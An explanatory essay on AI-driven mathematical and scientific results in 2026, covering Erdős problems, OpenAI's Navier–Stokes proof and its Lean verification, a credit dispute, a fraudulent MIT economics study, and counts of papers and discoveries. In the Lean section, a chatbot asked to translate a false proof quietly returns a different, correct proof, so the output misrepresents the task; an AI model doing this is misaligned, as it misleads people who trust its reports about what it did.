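Bloom used to criticise people for treating his website as a test of AI, because the problems vary so much. Many that AI solved were obscure until the site made them popular, and the solutions were simple changes to well-known methods. When a developer runs a model through the entire list, it solves the neglected and easy problems first, and readers can't tell from a headline about ten Erdős problems which kind they were. Bloom estimated that by August 2026, AI had solved only three to five problems as important and difficult as the 68. He names the unit distance problem and problems 146 and 183 as famous ones that had already been the subject of many papers.

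Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof, suggested a way to think about a problem's difficulty apart from its fame. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t with a hint k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^k possible hints, so the difficulty is something like 2^k + t. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, although a valuable one, since almost everyone believed the conjecture. "Generalise the best known construction" is such common advice that it should also count as short. A third hint would be to use fields of increasing degree. Gowers guessed that the full list of hints was fairly short, and much shorter than for the proof that settled a related Erdős problem about distances, which brought several surprising ideas into geometry.

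He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because it could have found one by trying many things and getting lucky. The unit distance, Jacobian and non-sofic results are all constructions that disprove a general claim, and so are Astra's answers to problems 1 and 74. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture spend most of their time trying to prove it, which leaves counterexamples for a system to find through long searches. But three of Astra's five solutions in Epoch's test are proofs, so this can't explain all of its successes there.

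Importance also depends on what other mathematicians learn from a result. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, said the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest conjecture that AI had helped to settle, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Andrew Blumberg, of Columbia University, was less impressed. He said that Smale had put the conjecture on his list because Smale expected a solution to teach people something about the structure of mathematics, and that a single counterexample mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials. That judgement now looks a little harsh, because Speyer and Tao soon found an explanation and others soon found whole families of examples.

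Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught us something new about the problem. For unit distances, his answer was a moderate yes, because the proof showed that deep number theory has more bearing on geometry than people suspected, though it gave geometers no powerful new tools. Problem 1 may take longer to assess. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. Astra's disproof doesn't establish how large a set has to be before it beats a given fraction of 2^n. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He regards his explanation as a placeholder until someone writes a proper paper.

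## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Millennium Prize Problems are the most famous list of open problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents had solved a second, which concerns the flow of fluids.

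### A whirl that keeps speeding up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid that nothing can compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f and ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion, which can strengthen small swirls, while viscosity smooths them out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity.

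Mathematicians settled the question for two dimensions decades ago, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In three dimensions, the main quantity they can control is the total energy, which isn't enough to rule out a blowup. Suppose a round whirl shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy halves. It also turns in a quarter of the time. If the whirl keeps shrinking this way and each step takes a quarter as long as the last, infinitely many steps take only four-thirds as long as the first. The speed becomes infinite without requiring more energy than the whirl started with. The difficulty is finding out whether the equations allow any flow to behave like this.

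Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the official statement of the problem, which offers four ways to win the prize.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | What a winner must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | extends forever | none | smooth flows stay smooth |
| B | repeats like a tiled pattern | none | smooth flows stay smooth |
| C | extends forever | allowed if smooth | some flow breaks down |
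| D | repeats like a tiled pattern | allowed if smooth | some flow breaks down |

OpenAI claims C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), an outside paper that reuses part of the construction, restates the main theorem: for any viscosity above zero, some smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest so that its speed grows without bound as time approaches 1. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time, and the fluid's energy stays bounded.

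The rules allow a force, but it must stay smooth even at the moment of blowup. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force, but that force normally blows up too. The agents had to find a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth. Their flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, in OpenAI's words, "like spaghetti". At the middle of the vortex, the radius of the core shrinks as the square root of the time remaining before blowup, so with a hundredth of the time left it is a tenth as wide.

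### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the unfinished model on all six that were open, plus a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI describes what followed in roughly this order:

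1. Researchers gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. Some groups worked on statements A and B, and others on C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Other agents tried easier problems. About 100 of them worked for some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, and found a blowup that needs no outside force.
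3. The researchers now thought Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
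5. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents running at once reached the proof.
6. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output, or roughly 13 million for each of 10,000 agents. All the problems together took 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The success rate is at least partly known this time, because OpenAI tried six Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, but it did not say exactly how many smaller problems it had tried.

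Outsiders know the process only from the company's announcement. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on how to search for a blowup without a force, notes that OpenAI's two mathematical papers describe no method.

### What a Lean check leaves to people

For a proof this long, a Lean check is a much better guarantee of the logic than a referee's review. People still have two jobs to do, one of which is easy.

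Looking for unproved assumptions is the easy job. Someone writing in Lean can put the word "sorry" where a proof should go, or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A cheat could make the blowup an axiom and finish in one line. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a reader would quickly spot an extra one.

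The harder job is to confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means. A reader has to compare its definitions of a smooth force, a solution, finite energy and so on with Fefferman's. If a definition required the force to be smooth only before time 1, and not at time 1 itself, the leftover trick would prove the theorem almost immediately. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would be trivial. Checking the definitions still takes far less work than checking 166 pages of argument, which is why mathematicians gained confidence in the result so quickly.

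Neither job shows whether the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might have believed the false proof.

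They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function's output using m + 4 derivatives of its input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, because it adds up a different series. The paper and the code also bound the effect of pressure by different formulas, proved by different arguments, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other.

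The extra derivative doesn't invalidate the theorem. Smooth functions have derivatives of every order, so the proof can use a fifth derivative instead of a fourth, and the Lean proof goes through with the weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that it needs the same peer review as any other. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has since said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians are trying to read is not the one Lean has checked.

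The same paper argues that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. It shows that this task is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can solve. This limit applies to methods meant to work for all texts, so a patient expert could still compare one paper with its code.

### The proof's standing in December

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require that a solution has been in print in a qualifying publication for two years and has won general acceptance. Clay couldn't have considered the proof before September 2028, even if a journal had printed it on the day of the announcement. In November, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), an outside work, still cited the proof as a manuscript.

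OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 3 December the Estonian commentator Port noted in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not offered it. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Martin Bridson, the institute's president, as saying of that proof that the rules dated from a "pre-AI era" and that "we haven't decided". The same difficulty applies to the Navier–Stokes proof.

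Experts seem fairly sure that the theorem is true but much less sure of the paper. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled that the problem was solved. Anders Hansen, one of the three who found the mismatches, thinks the Lean code represents a solution. But at the end of October mathematicians were still trying to follow the written argument. Some are working on their own versions. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites sections of OpenAI's manuscript and constructs a self-similar flow, one that keeps its shape as it shrinks. Part II corrects the remaining error with oscillating pulses.

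A stronger result may soon supersede OpenAI's. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to prove a blowup with no outside force. Such a blowup would disprove A or B. It could also prove C or D, which allow an outside force but don't require one. However, a key step depends on numerical data that they had not released with the paper, so outsiders could not yet fully check the proof.

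### A rumour and a year of drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also the subject of the rumour that had prompted OpenAI's work. They had spent nearly a year on related equations, with help from Claude and Codex. The rumour exaggerated their results. They had found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and had verified it in Lean on 22 August, but they had not solved a Millennium problem. They also believed they had a blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

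Both teams owed their approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a flow could blow up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might help them construct a flow that did. They added together infinitely many smooth flows so that the sum blew up. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the total force was rough, so their results didn't meet Clay's requirements. The two AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the total force smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

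OpenAI contacted the pair on 6 September, after finishing its own proof. It says it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and offered a joint release that would recognise their priority. The two sides give different accounts of the conversations, but they did not reach an agreement. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later. The pair had hurried, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of their papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

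The more serious question was whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, where they had kept their drafts. Buckmaster said that he asked OpenAI this and did not get an answer, but that he was not accusing anyone. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* nevertheless reported that he had accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach.

OpenAI first said, on 8 September, that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Later, according to Hindustan Times, it said it had investigated and found that what Buckmaster typed into Codex "could not have influenced the system in any way", even through training.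 Outsiders can't test this much stronger claim, and Mestre was in the same position with Anthropic over the enzyme system.

The approach is weak evidence of copying. Few people were working on forced blowups, but two of the official problem's four versions include a force, and OpenAI gave those versions to separate groups. The Spanish papers were also public, so agents with a stored copy of the internet could have found the approach on their own. The Euler results also differ, since Buckmaster and Alpöge used a force and OpenAI's agents did not. Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts probably didn't contain a full solution to Navier–Stokes, because they didn't claim to have one. Even if the drafts had leaked, a person or an agent would still have had to deal with ordinary viscosity, which profoundly changes how a fluid behaves.

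OpenAI says the rumour helped. It contained no mathematics, but it suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach, which is a good reason to spend several million dollars on an attempt. Van den Essen had a similar advantage, because he already knew the Jacobian counterexample existed when he looked for an elementary route to it.

Buckmaster also objected to how OpenAI described the human role. He said the company first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. OpenAI's published account describes researchers who chose the problems, moved agents between them, supplied the Euler result and circulated the best ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. The process looks more like running a large research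 institute than typing in a question, though the agents seem to have done nearly all of the technical work.

*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), one of the papers from Buckmaster's side, credits people with a larger share of the work. They supplied the ideas for adapting the Spanish method, while Claude and Codex wrote most of the text, tracked the constants and formalized the argument in Lean.

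Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presented the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools on unpublished work. That question remains even if OpenAI's denial is accurate, because a company that sells research tools and competes with its customers for results can hear that a customer is close to a result and put 10,000 agents on the same problem without opening the customer's files.

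### Correct, and hard to learn from

Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a joint declaration. The signatories ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026. Tao (2026) wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions and that he regretted not having had time to consult more widely. The signatories called the aims of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned". They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which takes time and depends on people working with one another. They also saw a threat to other kinds of intellectual work.

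More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in one of the two responses that the objections would not age well. He pointed out that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb. He wrote that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

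Nguyen is right about the history, but the groups in his example had human authors who could answer questions about their own parts, and the Navier–Stokes paper has no such author. Campante says in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that Tao has remarked on how hard the paper is to understand. Critics quoted in The Week's *Proof* complained that OpenAI had used brute force, and that an opaque solution could deprive people of what they would have learned while finding a clearer one.

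The result has no immediate practical use, since a real fluid consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. Mathematicians care because they want to know what the equations are capable of. Fefferman explained that they prefer a blowup in space without walls because a wall may cause the singularity, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". For the same reason, a blowup without a force would be more informative than OpenAI's, which has one. The paper has still been of some use to other researchers. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* applied its variables to a different flow within days.

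Later proofs have widened the gap between checking a result and understanding it. On the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that support Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the hypothesis is true before anyone can explain why. Alpöge had chosen the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

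OpenAI handled its next Millennium claim more cautiously. In October it announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. It asked five outside physicists to examine the proof first. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines of it, matched the problem. Confirming this is the harder job left to people when a proof is checked in Lean. Of the 1,147-page written version they said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had not released that version when they reported, so other mathematicians could not begin to study the argument.

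Campante, an economist, expects all this to make human experts more valuable, because someone has to work out what a proof means before anyone can use it. He may be right that demand for experts will grow, but the declaration raises the concern that new ones may be harder to train, because mathematicians have usually become experts by spending years on problems that models may now solve first.

### The 722 manuscripts

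On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". The counts may differ because some results take up more than one manuscript.

Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. An outsider checking a result with a Lean proof can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, but the other results need full refereeing. If a specialist took two weeks over each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 28 years of work. If, for example, a third of them had no Lean proof and one in twenty of those was wrong, the release would contain about a dozen false theorems that looked no different from the true ones.

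Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new, so each manuscript also needs a literature search. Such a search would have spared OpenAI its embarrassment over ten Erdős problems in 2025. Bloom had already done much of this work for the results that solved some of his 68 chosen Erdős problems, but no such list covers most of the other manuscripts. At the Royal Society in late October, Kevin Buzzard complained that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

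## Economic evidence: a disowned study and the count of papers

A result from one model is weak evidence about whether a whole laboratory or field is moving faster. An economist could test this by giving an AI tool to some scientists, making others wait for it, and comparing what the two groups discover. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, appeared to have data from such an experiment.

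*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reports that a large US firm gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who developed new materials for healthcare, optics and manufacturing. They worked in 221 teams, and the firm chose at random which teams got the tool in each of three waves, starting in May 2022. Teams still waiting for the tool served as the comparison group. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that teams were producing 17% more product prototypes more than a year after getting it.

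This would have been unusually strong evidence. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the better scientists had chosen to use AI, and a prototype is closer to a useful result than a paper is. In the study's account, the tool took over 57% of the work of thinking up materials, so scientists spent more time deciding which of its suggestions to test. The top tenth of scientists raised their output by 81% because they could recognise the promising suggestions, while the bottom third gained little and spent a lot of money on false leads. These results are roughly what one would expect if good ideas are harder to pick out than to produce.

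Toner-Rodgers described the tool as a set of graph neural networks, not a chatbot. These networks represent a material as a network of atoms and bonds. A scientist entered the desired properties, and the tool generated structures that might have them. It had learned from known materials and their properties, not from scientific papers. He used an LLM only when analysing the data, to sort more than 1.6 million entries from the scientists' work logs into types of task. So even if the data were real, the study would provide almost no evidence about whether LLMs can make discoveries by combining what they have read.

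### Six months of praise

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT professor who had just shared the Nobel Prize in economics, called the study "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored". The findings fit neither man's views, since Autor hoped AI would help less specialised workers do expert work and Acemoglu doubted that it would do much for productivity. Dugan and Lahart, who investigated the study for the Wall Street Journal in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, thought the mixed findings resembled "the messiness of real life". Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2024, and it was cited in testimony to Congress the same month. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

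In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper. The technology seemed too good for 2022, and he couldn't see why a company would keep such a success secret. The two professors took the matter to MIT. On 16 May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT.

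MIT cited student privacy and did not say what its review had found. Dugan and Lahart concluded that the student appears to have invented the entire study. Corning and 3M, the only two US materials companies Elkan could think of with as many scientists as in the study, both said they had not run the experiment or shared data with the student. An April 2024 draft had 421 teams of scientists, 200 more than the later versions. The student told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the data-use agreement, after the company wanted to pull out. He did not answer the reporters' calls and messages.

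The claims lasted so long partly because the paper didn't name the firm, so readers had nobody to ask. The secrecy did not look odd, because economists often work with confidential company data. Michael Stutzer, quoted in *The authors of research papers have no obligation to share their data* (2023), complained that finance journals favour papers with a unique dataset from a firm. The firm often makes the researcher promise not to show the data to anyone, including the referees. These journals therefore reward researchers for using data that others often cannot check.

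Readers could still have found problems in the paper itself. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's blog post, points out that very few companies employ so many people to discover materials, and hardly any spread them so evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant, which is rare in a trial this complicated. But the post appeared only after MIT's announcement, and until then most of the people discussing the paper were economists.

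One reader had raised doubts in public months earlier. He asked, among other things, whether a first-year student had time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields. In Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud*, he recalls people telling him that even asking was a breach of etiquette, although others had doubts in private. He suggests that economists ask where the data came from in every study of a private company, as a bank asks every borrower where the down payment came from, so that asking doesn't imply an accusation.

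Now that the study has been disowned, whether AI helps materials scientists is as uncertain as it was before the study appeared. Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke out because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science. Bazzichi and colleagues still cited it in 2026 to support their model of automated research.

### The first trace of a language model

Anyone can count preprints, unlike the records of a private laboratory. In a 2025 paper in Science, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They used arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science among other fields; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which is mostly social science and law. They left out papers in the main AI categories so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the results.

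Few authors say whether they used an LLM, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the wording of abstracts:

1. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them.
2. They measured how often each word appeared in sentences of the original and the rewritten abstracts.
3. For each later abstract, they estimated α, the share of its sentences that an LLM had probably altered. If P is the probability of a sentence's wording in human text and Q its probability in rewritten text, α is the value that makes the abstract's sentences most likely under the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ.
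4. They counted a paper as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1.

If a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones, a sentence containing it is, on that evidence alone, five times as likely to come from the rewritten set as from the human set. One such word doesn't prove that a text was rewritten, but the many words in an abstract can together provide stronger evidence.

The researchers treated the date of an author's first LLM-assisted paper as the date of adoption. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change for similar authors who never had such a paper. Adopters' output rose on all three sites.

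| Site | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | between 23.7% and 46.2% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions are a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern makes sense because people who write slowly in English have the most to gain from a machine that writes it for them. The pattern also suggests that much of the rise comes from faster writing. A biologist who saves three weeks on each manuscript can publish more without making more discoveries, unless she spends the saved time in the laboratory.

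Another finding better supports the idea that LLMs help people use neglected knowledge. After adopting LLMs, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. The researchers saw a similar change in what people read. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began opening more books and newer papers than people who came from Google. These changes are mostly small, and reading more widely falls far short of finding a new connection between two fields.

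### Good prose as a clue

Referees and editors have always used the writing as a rough clue to the care behind a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard formula for reading difficulty:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about −56, while one with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −12. The researchers measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

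More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of an LLM, but a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for more than 7,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. LLM-assisted abstracts were also more complex on average, so the papers with the most complex writing increasingly included weak ones.

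Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Within the LLM-assisted group, a more complex abstract may only mean that the model did more of the writing, and referees may mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot. June 2024 was also early to check for publication, since some of these preprints were only a few months old and mathematics journals can take years. The researchers adjusted for field and month of posting, and the conference scores aren't affected by publication delays.

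### Who counts as an adopter

The rise in output is hard to interpret because the method can class researchers as adopters only from papers they post, so those who post more have more chances to be flagged. Suppose two researchers each posted two papers a year before ChatGPT. Both now use an LLM lightly, with no effect on their output, and each of their papers has a one in five chance of being flagged. One wins a large grant and posts ten papers over the next year, while the other posts two. The chance of having at least one paper flagged is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, for the first researcher and 1 − 0.8^2, or 36%, for the second. The first will probably count as an adopter whose output rose fivefold, and the second will probably be placed in the comparison group.

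Nobody knows how much of the measured rise comes from this. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' productivity may affect when they adopt LLMs, and that those who choose to use LLMs may differ from those who don't. They report that a positive link survived many changes to the method, though its size varied. arXiv lists many authors by initials only, so two people can look like one. When the team kept only authors with full names, for instance, the rise was smaller.

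Other errors could hide an effect. The method covers only abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the LLM, and misses people who heavily edited the model's text or used it only for code or calculations. If some of these people are in the comparison group, the two groups are more alike than they should be. The data also end in June 2024, before the models used in most of the cases above existed.

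### More papers, much the same inside

In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the economist James Brand avoided having to identify AI users by studying all researchers together. He analysed the records of nearly all arXiv papers from about 20 years and the full text of a sample of about 70,000. The idea came partly from a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had multiplied the lines of code people wrote but had a much weaker effect on the number of software releases. Brand wanted to know whether research had a similar gap.

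Up to June 2026, AI was the only large field where the number of papers had obviously exploded, more than quadrupling in a few years. More than 40% of the computer science papers in his sample mentioned LLMs or something closely related. In other fields, growth had picked up only slightly, and only recently. This is consistent with the findings about adopters. If a fifth of authors adopted LLMs and wrote 36% more, the total would rise by only about 7%, which is easy to miss when the number of papers was already growing.

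Brand also found a possible reason to discount the gains per author. People who had posted on arXiv before 2020 had their names on noticeably more papers after 2022. But when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the rise disappeared, because teams had grown. The number of papers per person goes up when colleagues add one another's names, even if the group writes no more papers.

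Brand then checked whether each paper contained more. The number of figures, tables and theorems had hardly changed, and the share of papers with a link to code was rising no faster than before ChatGPT. He says these measures are crude, since one excellent theorem is worth more than six trivial ones.

Brand's most surprising result came from having GPT-5.4 agents review 4,800 proofs from papers of different years. If mathematicians were checking their proofs with an LLM before posting them, the errors an LLM can catch should have become rarer. Instead, these errors were, if anything, more common in 2025, and they included simple algebra mistakes. Brand did not confirm the errors himself, and many of the complaints were about missing or unclear steps. Still, an imperfect reviewer can show a change over time if it is equally imperfect for every year. Most likely, many authors in 2025 still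 weren't using LLMs to check their proofs, even though the models could already do so.

Some of this changed in 2026. By METR's count, arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and finite structures such as networks, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so January was an ordinary month and the season is unlikely to explain the doubling. Brand's check of proofs ends before this rise. Other areas of mathematics grew by very different amounts. Combinatorics may have grown so much because many of its problems can be stated briefly, including a large part of the Erdős list. METR calls the count a useful starting point but warns that it is not an index of discoveries.

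### Eight hundred papers and readers for two hundred

If the number of papers doubles but people can't check them any faster, a field can end up with no more confirmed useful results than before. Suppose specialists in a field post 400 papers a month, and one in ten contains a result that others could build on. The specialists have time to check 200 papers a month properly. If they choose them at random, they will confirm about 20 useful results. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens when output doubles but the time for checking doesn't.

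| | Before | Twice the papers, same quality | Twice the papers, extra ones weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers posted | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Useful results in them | 40 | 80 | 44 |
| Papers that specialists check | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Useful results confirmed | 20 | 20 | 11 |

In the middle column, LLMs have doubled the number of good results, but the field confirms the same number as before. In the last column, where only one in a hundred of the extra papers is good, the field confirms fewer, because specialists spend time on weak papers that they would have spent on better ones.

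The example assumes that specialists choose papers at random. If they could tell which papers were worth checking, they would confirm all 80 useful results in the middle column and have time to spare. Real readers fall between these extremes, and they need clues to do better than chance. The finding about polished prose matters because it means readers lose one of the easy clues just as the number of papers is growing. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and university instead, which would undo some of the benefit of LLMs for researchers outside the English-speaking world.

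The capacity for checking may also grow. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI reviewers could look for inconsistent methods and verify claims. In combinatorics, Lean proofs would spare referees much of the work. But Brand suspects that human attention is one of the main bottlenecks, because he has to understand the work an LLM does for him and can follow only so much of it.

A paper count would be a poor measure of discovery even in a field with unlimited referees. A team can split one result into three papers or put three results in one. AlphaEvolve's matrix method, its faster kernel and its rule for Google's data centres all appeared in a single paper. A count also ignores importance, so the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture would add no more to the monthly total for combinatorics than a routine variation on a known bound.

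## Counting discoveries before and after 2026

Some public records track discovery more closely than a count of papers does. For an August 2026 note, METR collected the histories of reported software flaws, solved problems from published lists, and record-setting algorithms. In each history, it looked for a point after which results arrived faster.

Comparing the number of discoveries before and after 2026 doesn't depend on who gets the credit, but a new reporting rule or a sudden rise in spending would also change the trend.

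METR marked January 2026 on its charts as the date from which AI's effects might be visible. It chose the date for concreteness rather than estimating it from the data, and some series change trend at other times. The rate of solutions to Erdős problems rose in 2024, for reasons METR can't explain. Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month until June 2026 and more than ten times as many by October.

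AI agents collected all the data and did the analysis. METR audited their work but warns that mistakes probably remain. At least one series agrees with an independent source, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of cURL, a program that moves data over the internet. In *Daniel's week* of 18 September, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the project had published 45 flaws so far that year. His post *curl 8.23.0* (2026) announced 24 more on 14 October, which makes 69. Stenberg had put the project's all-time total at 206 on 24 June, and by 14 October it had risen by 33. Subtracting those 33 from the 69 leaves 36 flaws published in 2026 up to 24 June, the same number METR's agents found.

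### Flaws by the thousand

METR counted CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of flaws that attackers could use. cURL went from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 in less than six months. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, went from 6 to 39 by 5 August.

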